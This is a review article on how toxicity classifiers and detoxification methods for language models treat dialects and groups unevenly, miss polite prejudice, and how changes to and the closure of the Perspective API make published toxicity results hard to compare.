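Few studies directly test whether detoxifying larger or instruction-tuned models harms some dialects or groups more than others. Some recent studies measure damage only as an average. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that its method left the perplexity and accuracy of GPT-2 XL close to the original, and that it detoxified three models with about 7 billion parameters. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found more damage in multilingual models with 8 billion parameters. Detoxifying one of them with Spanish data raised its average perplexity on neutral text from 35 to about 123, while German data lowered it to about 24.

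*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 automatic filters that developers apply to training data and found that 13 were more likely to remove texts classified as African-American English than White-aligned ones. Its counts for C4 suggest a similar problem with an older word blocklist, which removed 37% of the documents classified as African-American English but only about 8% of all documents. Welbl and colleagues started their experiments from C4, so even their "unfiltered" model had learned from text that had already lost much of its African-American English.

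However, the classifier that identified the dialect was often wrong. Native speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts it most confidently labelled as African-American English. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a filter might reasonably remove. The blocklist also removed many texts the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, as its makers intended.

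Guardrails, the classifiers that check prompts and replies in deployed chatbots, show similar differences between groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on web sentences. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. Two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged.

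These percentages don't apply to ordinary web text. The rates for each group come from sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, and the annotators' sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. Stranisci and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered text, so their results are evidence of what the systems remove, not of how the removal changes a model.

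Developers train chatbots to produce replies that get high scores from reward models, which rate qualities such as helpfulness and safety. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Translating the prompts and replies into African-American English reduced how often the models gave the better reply the higher score, by 4 percentage points on average. When a user asked where to euthanise a sick dog, one model scored a supportive answer above a refusal if the text was in White-aligned English, but below it if the text was in African-American English.

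The reward models also gave higher scores to the White-aligned versions of replies, even after African-American English prompts. But the translations came from automatic rules, and some may have sounded odd. On tweets written by people, nine of the 17 models scored African-American English higher and six scored it lower. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African-American speakers rated a chatbot as less desirable when it used their dialect, so a preference for White-aligned replies isn't necessarily harmful. The drop in accuracy matters more, because it could lead a chatbot to give worse answers to people who write in African-American English.

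Some evidence also suggests that safety training can reduce differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored one on questions in African-American English. Accuracy differed by only 1%, and the uncensored version adjusted its style more strongly to the dialect. The test covered one pair of models and didn't involve toxicity steering, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2021 results apply to every chatbot.

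### Proposed remedies

Xu's and Welbl's teams both expect less biased classifiers to reduce the harm. The choice of classifier does affect what a filter removes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several filters to web text that named well-known people. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.11% of mentions of Western men and 0.13% of mentions of Western women. Another classifier, trained on Jigsaw's public comments, removed 0.3% of mentions of the men and 0.9% of mentions of the women. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured only what the filters removed. No comparison like Xu's has yet shown that a less biased classifier produces a less biased model.

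Better annotation, such as telling raters which dialect a text is probably in, would address the errors earlier. Xu and colleagues note that this can make labels more expensive, and that methods for training fair classifiers on biased labels are still far from perfect. Researchers also disagree about the right label for generated text. A member of a group may use a reclaimed slur safely, but Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so generally shouldn't use one. They therefore didn't give their raters this kind of information. Their argument applies to what a model writes, and a model may still need to understand such words when a user writes them.

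Faal and colleagues tried to correct the reward used in reinforcement learning by training the reward classifier to predict both toxicity and which groups a comment mentions, by gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Learning to recognise these mentions separately is meant to make the classifier less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity, but the training does not prevent it from doing so.

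They used this reward to train the small GPT-2 and tested it with Wikipedia prompts about different groups. Toxicity probability fell from 0.525 to 0.022 for prompts about women and from 0.434 to 0.020 for prompts about men, so the gap between them almost disappeared. Perplexity stayed close to the original for most groups. For prompts about African Americans, it fell from 83 to 78, whereas DAPT raised it to 89. But for prompts about religion, it rose from 71 to 95, compared with 77 under DAPT.

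These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of predicting identities. Faal and colleagues found that their classifier had a higher F1 score than a simpler one that predicted only toxicity (0.89 compared with 0.77). But they didn't train a language model with the simpler classifier as the reward, or compare the two classifiers' false positives for each group.

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct an LLM judge's toxicity scores without retraining the judge. The method replaces the group named in a sentence with other groups and checks how much the score changes. If the scores vary too much, the judge is prompted again, with instructions to ignore which group is named and to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. In the paper's example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. Because the judge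 is told to keep the scores close, more equal scores are weak evidence that its judgement has improved. Ren and colleagues apply the method to detecting hate speech and don't use the corrected scores to steer a model.

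## What harmful text do the classifiers miss?

Toxicity classifiers often miss prejudice and contempt expressed in polite language. They can also miss insults in languages they were barely trained on. Detoxification can leave this missed text in place while the toxicity scores improve. It also tends to remove harmless text that a classifier flags, as happened with text by and about minorities.

### Prejudice without rude words

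Implicit toxicity is harmful language without swear words or slurs. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) points out that it can even sound positive, as when someone praises an ethnic group's talent for sport and implies that its members are good at little else. It can also be an insinuation ("Funny how the till is always short after his shift") or polite contempt ("I'm sure she did her best, given where she comes from").

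Recognising such remarks often takes knowledge that isn't in the text. According to *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety testing, a reader may need common sense, knowledge of social norms and the ability to recognise euphemism, sarcasm and metaphor. Implicit remarks can still be severe. *SMARTER* (2025) describes a set of 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets in six categories: incitement to violence, threats, white grievance, language that treats a group as inferior, irony, and stereotypes and misinformation.

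A simplified classifier that only counts words shows why these remarks get low scores. Suppose 10% of its training comments are toxic, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If "idiot" is 30 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, its presence raises the odds to 30 to 9, a probability of 77%. The words in "I'm sure she did her best, given where she comes from" are common in both kinds of comment. Even if together they raised the odds by half, to 1.5 to 9, the probability would be 14%.

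Real classifiers also learn from combinations of words, but they still depend heavily on obvious ones. *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites an experiment in which adding curse words to ordinary text sharply raised its toxicity score without affecting the detection of hate speech. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports the same criticism of the Perspective API, mainly to explain its false positives.

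A classifier could learn to detect politely worded prejudice from labelled examples, but these are hard to collect. Researchers often find abusive posts by searching for keywords, which favours posts with swear words. In one Twitter collection gathered this way, 70% of posts contained profanity, according to Hartvigsen's team.

### ToxiGen

To provide more examples, Hartvigsen's team had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, about half the statements were meant to be toxic and half benign, so that a classifier couldn't do well by reacting to the group's name. More than 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

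Three people rated each of 792 statements for harm. They thought humans had written about 90% of the statements and found 30% harmful. The harmful share is well under half because GPT-3 didn't always write the kind of statement it was prompted for. In a smaller comparison, which used statements GPT-3 wrote with ordinary sampling, people agreed with only 68% of the "toxic" labels and 95% of the "benign" labels. Many statements labelled toxic in the full dataset are therefore probably harmless.

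The team then tested two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on the human-checked statements. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and both classifiers got 0.57. After further training on other ToxiGen statements, HateBERT reached 0.96 and RoBERTa 0.93.

The gains were much smaller on three sets of implicit hate written by people. HateBERT's scores rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, and RoBERTa's from 0.49–0.65 to 0.54–0.70. So much of the improvement on ToxiGen probably came from learning how GPT-3 writes. The low starting scores also show that the classifiers had difficulty with human-written text, not just machine-written text.

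### Testing DExperts on implicit hate

In 2026, Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen to test whether DExperts, which steers a model with an expert and an anti-expert, also works on implicit hate. They ran it on the small version of GPT-2 with the original expert models, generated one continuation per prompt, and used Perspective to flag the toxic ones.

| Prompts | Steering | Maximum length | Continuations flagged |
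|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | None | 20 tokens | 4.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | DExperts | 20 tokens | 0% |
| ToxiGen | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| ToxiGen | DExperts | 30 tokens | 1.5% |

Surana and colleagues call the difference between 0% and 1.5% a robustness gap. They attribute it to the anti-expert, which learned mostly from openly toxic comments. This is plausible, because the steering has no effect on a polite stereotype when the expert and the anti-expert assign it the same probability.

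The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it has no result for untreated GPT-2 on ToxiGen. If Perspective would have flagged 10% of the untreated continuations, then DExperts removed most of the toxicity that Perspective could detect, but if it would have flagged only 1.5%, DExperts removed none. The ten extra tokens may also account for some of the flags. The paper describes all of ToxiGen as implicitly toxic, although half of the dataset's statements were meant to be benign.

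Perspective's errors add uncertainty. It flagged 1.5% of continuations, or 15 in 1,000. The true number would be 150 if all 15 were toxic but Perspective caught only one toxic text in ten, or zero if it missed nothing and flagged all 15 only because they named a minority group. Surana and colleagues examined the failures and found compliments that implied an insult and stereotypes presented as facts, so at least some of the flags were probably right.

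The weakness could well lie in both the steering and the measurement. The anti-expert and Perspective both learned from comments that people had rated under Jigsaw's scheme, so both may miss the same stereotypes. To separate the two problems, researchers would need to run the model without steering on the same prompts, at the same length, and have people rate both sets of continuations.

The study also reports that DExperts took longer on ToxiGen, 3.2 seconds per continuation compared with 2.0. DExperts does the same calculation for every token, so raising the limit from 20 tokens to 30 would by itself increase the time to about 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues instead interpret the increase as the method doing more computation on difficult prompts and still failing.

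### When polite prejudice counts as success

Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 60 are openly abusive and 40 are politely prejudiced. A classifier catches 54 of the abusive ones and flags nothing else. The table compares two hypothetical steering methods, one that turns abuse into polite prejudice and one that replaces it with harmless text.

| | Openly abusive | Politely prejudiced | Harmless | Flagged | All harmful texts |
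|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 40 | 900 | 54 | 100 |
| Abuse becomes polite prejudice | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Abuse becomes harmless text | 0 | 40 | 960 | 0 | 40 |

The method that replaces slurs with politely worded prejudice leaves as many harmful texts as before. It would still be reported as a complete success, as would the other method, because both reduce the number of flagged texts to zero.

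A slightly better classifier wouldn't help much to distinguish the two methods. If it also caught one in ten of the politely prejudiced texts, it would flag 58 texts before steering, 10 after the method that makes abuse polite (a fall of 83%), and 4 after the method that removes abuse (a fall of 93%). Human raters could easily see the difference, but only if their sample included texts that the classifier had scored as harmless.

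Real steering probably falls somewhere between these extremes. In a small test by Hartvigsen and colleagues, GPT-3 wrote one statement for each of 62 toxic prompts, and people judged 42 of the statements toxic. When the team steered GPT-3 towards lower HateBERT scores, people still judged 25 of the statements (40%) toxic.

### The same insult in two languages

A classifier can also miss an open insult if it doesn't recognize the word. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of a short English sentence. Perspective scored the sentence 0.10 with an abusive Hindi word that is common in Indian posts written in English, and 0.97 with the equivalent English insult. Another sentence scored 0.18 with an Indian slang term that blends "press" with "prostitutes", and 0.71 with the term spelled out.

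To find more such words, the researchers collected 73 million tweets from seven countries and picked out words unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They then put each word into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and measured how the scores changed. Some local slurs barely raised the scores, while harmless words such as "Muslim" raised them considerably. Raters from each country mostly agreed with the researchers about which words were offensive, although the pattern was less clear for Nigeria.

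Jigsaw has since changed Perspective's model, so the exact scores may no longer hold.

Perspective makes the opposite error in German, scoring text as too toxic. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and then machine translations of the same tweets into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations. A moderator using a threshold of 0.7 would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

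Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation, so the translation software probably did not soften the insults. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopaedia entries should rarely contain abuse in any language. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of ten exact values, which suggests a fault in the model.

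Nogara and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because outsiders can't inspect Perspective. The cause may be that Perspective used a different model for German. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* that it had separate single-language networks for German and Portuguese, but nobody has shown that the German network caused the high scores.

### Seventeen languages and one classifier

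Jain's team extended the RealToxicityPrompts approach to 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each. They split web documents in half instead of single sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. They found too little toxic text in nine languages, so they added machine translations, which make up about 17% of the whole set. They tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, with ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt.

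The three multilingual models in the table had the lowest average toxicity scores in Russian and Dutch and high scores in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises as the amount of text available in a language falls.

| Model | Languages with most text | Medium | Languages with least text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
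| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

The trend is weak for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its average rises by only 0.019, and its toxicity probability goes from 26% to 29%, then down to 27%. Perspective scored the text in every language, so the differences reflect both what the models wrote and how Perspective treats each language. In Nogara's study, the typical German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its own English translation, more than four times the rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the high scores in Hindi and Czech could come from the models, the classifier or both, and Jain's team had no human ratings to tell these apart.

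Perspective may also miss harmful text at the end of long continuations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters, compared with 96 for the smallest BLOOMZ model. If Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, as a 2023 study found, it didn't score the end of many GPT-3.5 Turbo continuations.

Comparisons within one language avoid some of these problems. In English, a version of Google's Gemma trained on preferences from AI models had lower toxicity scores than one trained on human preferences. Jain and colleagues suggest that an AI model's toxicity ratings may be closer to Perspective's than to a person's, and that data selected by models may contain too few examples of veiled toxicity. If so, part of the improvement reflects agreement between the AI models and Perspective.

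Another approach is to translate text into English and use an English classifier. Dan and colleagues say that this can be competitive because English classifiers are more mature, but that translation can add or hide toxicity.

Jain's team also compared Perspective with the guardrail Llama Guard and found a correlation of 0.78 between their scores on the English texts. Where the two disagreed most, Perspective was better at detecting open toxicity, hate speech and derogatory language, while Llama Guard detected subtler unsafe text and other kinds of danger. For example, Llama Guard can recognise an inappropriate web address without seeing the page, according to *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a summary from the Allen Institute for AI.

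Using both classifiers would catch more harmful text than using either alone. However, Llama Guard is meant to detect unsafe content, which includes many things that aren't toxic, rather than polite prejudice in particular. The comparison doesn't show how many stereotypes it catches.

### Rude, uncivil or hateful?

Some misses happen because researchers use a toxicity score to measure something else, such as incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had labeled as civil or uncivil. No score threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

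F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the texts we want to find that the classifier flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. A classifier that found half of the uncivil tweets, but wrongly flagged three tweets for every one it flagged correctly, would have a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.33. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give an F1 of 0.33.

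Politicians can be uncivil without being rude in the way online commenters are. For example, many people would call "My opponent has never cared whether your children are safe" uncivil, though it contains no insulting word. A blunt word in a tweet about a tragedy might also raise the toxicity score even though the tweet isn't uncivil to anyone.

The harmful text that classifiers miss affects published claims about politics. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied an automatic classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility had risen by 23% in a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list it among studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure a different concept without acknowledging the mismatch. The trend could still be real, since a classifier that misjudges many tweets can detect a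 change in the average if its errors stay constant. But the score would also rise if politicians had only replaced polite contempt with ruder words.

### Better than the alternatives

Perspective still did better than most academic models in a realistic test of hate-speech detection. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

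The researchers used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which matches hate speech more closely than its general toxicity score does. They measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision as its threshold is lowered to catch more of the hateful tweets. A random ranking would score about 0.7%, the share of tweets that are hateful.

| Tweets | Perspective | Best open hate-speech model |
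|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.8% |

Perspective did better on every sample in the table except the German one, where the two were nearly equal, and the Nigerian one. It also beat two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, on all of them.

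Religious hate may partly explain why the result for India was high even though the Hindi insult scored 0.10. It made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, mostly as Islamophobia, and such tweets may name their targets openly. Average precision also depends on how common hate is, and India had the largest share, at 1.7%.

All the results are poor in absolute terms. On English tweets, Perspective's average precision was 10.1%, compared with 58.9% on existing academic datasets and 95.1% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. Even the best classifier for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50%. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public models make too many errors to remove hate speech without human review.

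## Can toxicity results be compared across years?

Toxicity scores from different years are comparable only if someone rescores all the texts with the same version of the classifier. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained the Perspective API while researchers were relying on it, and gave them no way to call an older version. Two papers published two years apart could therefore report the same metric from the same API but have used different classifiers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the API.

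### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are the first halves of sentences written by people, and they come with toxicity scores from 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both halves in February 2023.

| | 2020 scores | February 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
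| Average score of second halves | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% drop in the number of toxic prompts, but these counts give 46%.

Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. A prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with swear words in unusual spellings or compounds, which the older version had missed. One of these, "They have made assloads of animated shorts", rose from 0.14 to 0.60 even though it is crude rather than hostile.

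These examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, so they don't show what a typical change was like. Many of the prompts rescored as non-toxic contained "black", "white" or "sex". A lower score could mean that the new version had stopped rating harmless uses of these words as toxic, or that it had started to miss insults. The paper has no human ratings to show which explanation is right.

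### Mixing old and new scores

A toxicity experiment uses the classifier twice, first to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic and then to score the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues compared three combinations:

| | Prompt scores | Continuation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Results as published | Old | Old |
| Common practice | Old | New |
| Consistent rescoring | New | New |

Researchers usually score only the continuations because the dataset already contains scores for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues call this practice incorrect, since it combines scores from two conflicting versions of the API. When they rescored only the continuations for the five models from the original 2020 paper, the toxicity metrics fell. Rescoring the prompts as well raised the metrics again, especially for toxic prompts.

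The second step changes no continuation and no continuation's score. It only moves prompts between groups. Suppose a model has these toxicity probabilities on 1,000 prompts, with all continuations scored by the new version:

| Prompts | Number | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic in both versions | 100 | 70% |
| Toxic only in the old version | 100 | 30% |
| Non-toxic in both versions | 800 | 20% |

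With the old labels, the toxicity probability is 50% on toxic prompts and 20% on non-toxic ones. The new labels move the middle row into the non-toxic group, and the figures become 70% and 21%. Both groups look worse, although the overall figure stays at 26%. The old toxic group had a lower average because it included many mild prompts, such as the one about an IoT product.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. On toxic prompts, 10.7% of the continuations from OpenAI's text-curie-001 were originally scored as toxic. The common practice of rescoring only the continuations lowered this to 9.0%, which suggests that the model was less toxic than first reported. Rescoring the prompts as well raised it to 12.8%, which suggests that the model was more toxic.

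The old labels are less of a problem when researchers compare methods on the same prompts and score all the continuations at the same time, since the labels then only define a fixed list of prompts. They are still misleading about how toxic a model is after a toxic prompt, because nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic no longer count as toxic.

### The HELM ranking

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark from Stanford University that adds new models as they appear. In its toxicity test, a model generates five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM kept each model's original scores, so models added at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

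Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 HELM models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, at least 11 of them only because other models' scores changed. The model text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, where 1st is least toxic. On expected maximum toxicity, 18 models' scores changed and 21 models changed rank. Recently added models kept the same scores, as we would expect if the API had changed before they were added.

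Small changes in score caused large changes in rank because many of the models were nearly tied. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place had toxic fractions of 8.3% and 10.1%. If toxic prompts are as common in HELM's sample as in the full dataset, each model's figure comes from about 1,100 continuations, and the 12-place rise came from about 19 texts. In samples this small, chance alone could move a model's figure by more than 1.5 percentage points. The middle of the ranking was therefore unreliable even before the classifier changed.

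The least toxic models hardly moved. Most of them came from Cohere, the company behind the research lab where Pozzobon worked, and HELM's settings may have made them look less toxic. By default, HELM used the single most likely token at each step. Some companies' APIs may have applied this setting strictly, which would probably have made all five continuations identical. HELM counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so five copies of the same insult give a toxic fraction of 20% instead of 100%.

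The published figures fit this explanation. For Cohere's models, the toxic fraction on toxic prompts is about a fifth of the toxicity probability, which is what five identical continuations would produce. For example, command-medium-beta had a toxic fraction of 1.8% and a toxicity probability of 9.0%. If its continuations were identical, counting every copy would raise its toxic fraction to 9.0%, similar to many models in the lower half of the ranking. The ratio would also be a fifth if no prompt led to more than one toxic continuation, but that would be surprising across so many toxic prompts.

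HELM also used Perspective's score for the first section of text the API identified, while the 2020 procedure used the score for the whole text. HELM's results are therefore not comparable with those of most detoxification papers, even if Perspective scored all the texts on the same day.

### A new method that only looks better

A classifier that has become more lenient can make a new steering method seem to beat an old one. Suppose researchers tested an old method on five prompts in 2021, and others tested a new method on the same prompts in 2023. For each prompt, the table gives the highest toxicity score among the continuations.

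| Prompt | Old method, scored in 2021 | Old method, rescored in 2023 | New method, scored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the same version of the classifier scores both methods, the new method is worse than the old one on every prompt. But if the second team copies the old method's results from the 2021 paper, the new method seems to lower expected maximum toxicity from 0.47 to 0.38.

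The score also changed for UDDIA, a 2022 method that steers GPT-2 away from toxic and biased text during generation. Its expected maximum toxicity was 33.2% in the original paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. The 9.6-percentage-point drop is about twice the gap between GeDi and DExperts in the 2021 comparison.

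The UDDIA paper took its results for older methods from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the original comparison. We would expect this if UDDIA was first scored with a version of the API that gave lower toxicity scores than the version used for the older methods. DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic relative to the others after rescoring. The date of scoring can't easily explain this shift, because DAPT's original scores came from the same 2021 paper as those of the other older methods. The new version of the API probably scored the kind of text DAPT produced differently.

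No single conversion factor can correct the old results, because the methods' scores changed by different amounts. However, untreated GPT-2, DExperts, GeDi and PPLM kept almost the same ranking on expected maximum toxicity. Comparisons within one paper, where the same classifier version scored everything, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) warn in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* that their Perspective results are "only a snapshot in time". Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the date they were scored, and rescore other teams' continuations before comparing methods. If a team has not released its continuations, others should assume that its scores are out of date. The maintainers of a benchmark like HELM could also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they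 add a model. If those scores had changed, the maintainers would know to rescore every model.

### Why Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier

Jigsaw built Perspective for moderators of online comments, and a classifier that never changed would have become less useful to them as people invented new slurs and disguised old ones with emoji or misspellings. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, give these changes in language as reasons for moving to Charformer, the character-based model. In one test, they replaced letters in comments with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". All the classifiers got worse as more letters were replaced, but the new model did better than the existing Perspective API at every level of replacement.

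Jigsaw introduced this model for ten new languages on December 9, 2021, and planned to move the other languages to it later. Moving English to it could explain the new scores for English prompts in 2023, especially for unusual spellings, but the paper gives no date for that move.

Jigsaw also needed to fix known biases. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the fifth, which was in use by 2018. The first version did badly on test sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", while the fifth performed much more evenly across identity terms. If Jigsaw had frozen the first version to keep research results comparable, harmless comments containing those words would have kept getting high scores.

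Retraining a classifier can make old and new toxicity results incomparable even when its accuracy barely changes. On English comments, Lees and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.974 for the existing API and 0.977 for the new model. AUC depends only on whether toxic texts score higher than harmless ones. If a new version halved every score, its AUC would stay the same, but no text would score above 0.5 and every model's toxicity probability would drop to zero.

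By 2023, AI developers were using Perspective, a tool built for moderation, as a standard measure of toxicity. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all tested models with Perspective and RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers needed a version that stayed the same so they could compare results over time, while moderators needed the latest one. Jigsaw could have served both groups by numbering its versions and keeping the old ones available. Instead, it posted some changes to an online group and told users that it couldn't announce every update.

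### The end of the service

Perspective API will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to an email Jigsaw sent to users in early January 2026. qixils (2026) copied the email into *Add Perspective API*, a proposed addition to an online list of discontinued Google products. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool and that its own mission has moved on to new challenges. It stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it is not offering direct help with moving to another tool.

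Demand may have fallen among publishers, but many researchers had come to depend on the API. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison point for other toxicity or hate-speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

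The true total is probably higher. Hartmann and colleagues couldn't obtain the full text of 57 papers that looked relevant, and they found 12 of the 241 only by tracing where datasets had come from. The division into types is less certain than the total. One researcher labelled the papers by hand. Labels from a language model, used as a check, matched the researcher's 97% of the time on whether to include a paper, but only 80% of the time on the type of use. The researcher reconsidered every disagreement and changed three labels.

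### What the archive preserves

Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. They queried the API between May 22 and August 28, 2026, and recorded six scores for each snippet, including toxicity, insult and threat. About a third of the snippets come from Civil Comments, and the collection also includes RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective returned no score for 4% of the texts they submitted, mostly because those texts were in unsupported languages.

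The archive lets researchers run another classifier on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. They can also study how Perspective changed by comparing scores for RealToxicityPrompts from 2020, 2023 and 2026, since the files from the 2023 rescoring are still available in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*. The 2026 scores can also be used to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic again.

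The archive contains only identifiers and scores, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets. This is easy for RealToxicityPrompts, but people may have deleted some of the social media posts in other collections. The API never reported which version produced a score, so the archive records the time of each query. Researchers can't use the archive to recover the scores that an older version would have given.

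After 2026, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to get Perspective scores for text from new models or steering methods. Researchers will then be able to compare a toxicity probability from a 2021 paper with a new result only if the old continuations still exist and another classifier scores both sets. Those who still have access to Perspective can rescore their old continuations until December 31, 2026, which would at least give those texts scores from the same period.

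Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, its instructions to raters and its remaining data on score distributions. Jigsaw does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The datasets it published earlier are not enough to rebuild the classifier. Civil Comments contains about 2 million comments, whereas Lees and colleagues trained their model on 38 million labelled records that Jigsaw has kept private.

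## What could replace a single classifier as the measure?

With the Perspective API about to close, researchers can turn to other classifiers, guard models, or LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to rate text. They will have to check any of these against human ratings, but people disagree about what is toxic. Some of that disagreement is chance, and some depends on who the raters are, what they believe and what question they are asked.

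### Why raters disagree

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African-American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing (one began "Where is white history month?"). The participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how their answers correlated with their ratings of the anti-Black posts.

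| Participant's view | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |

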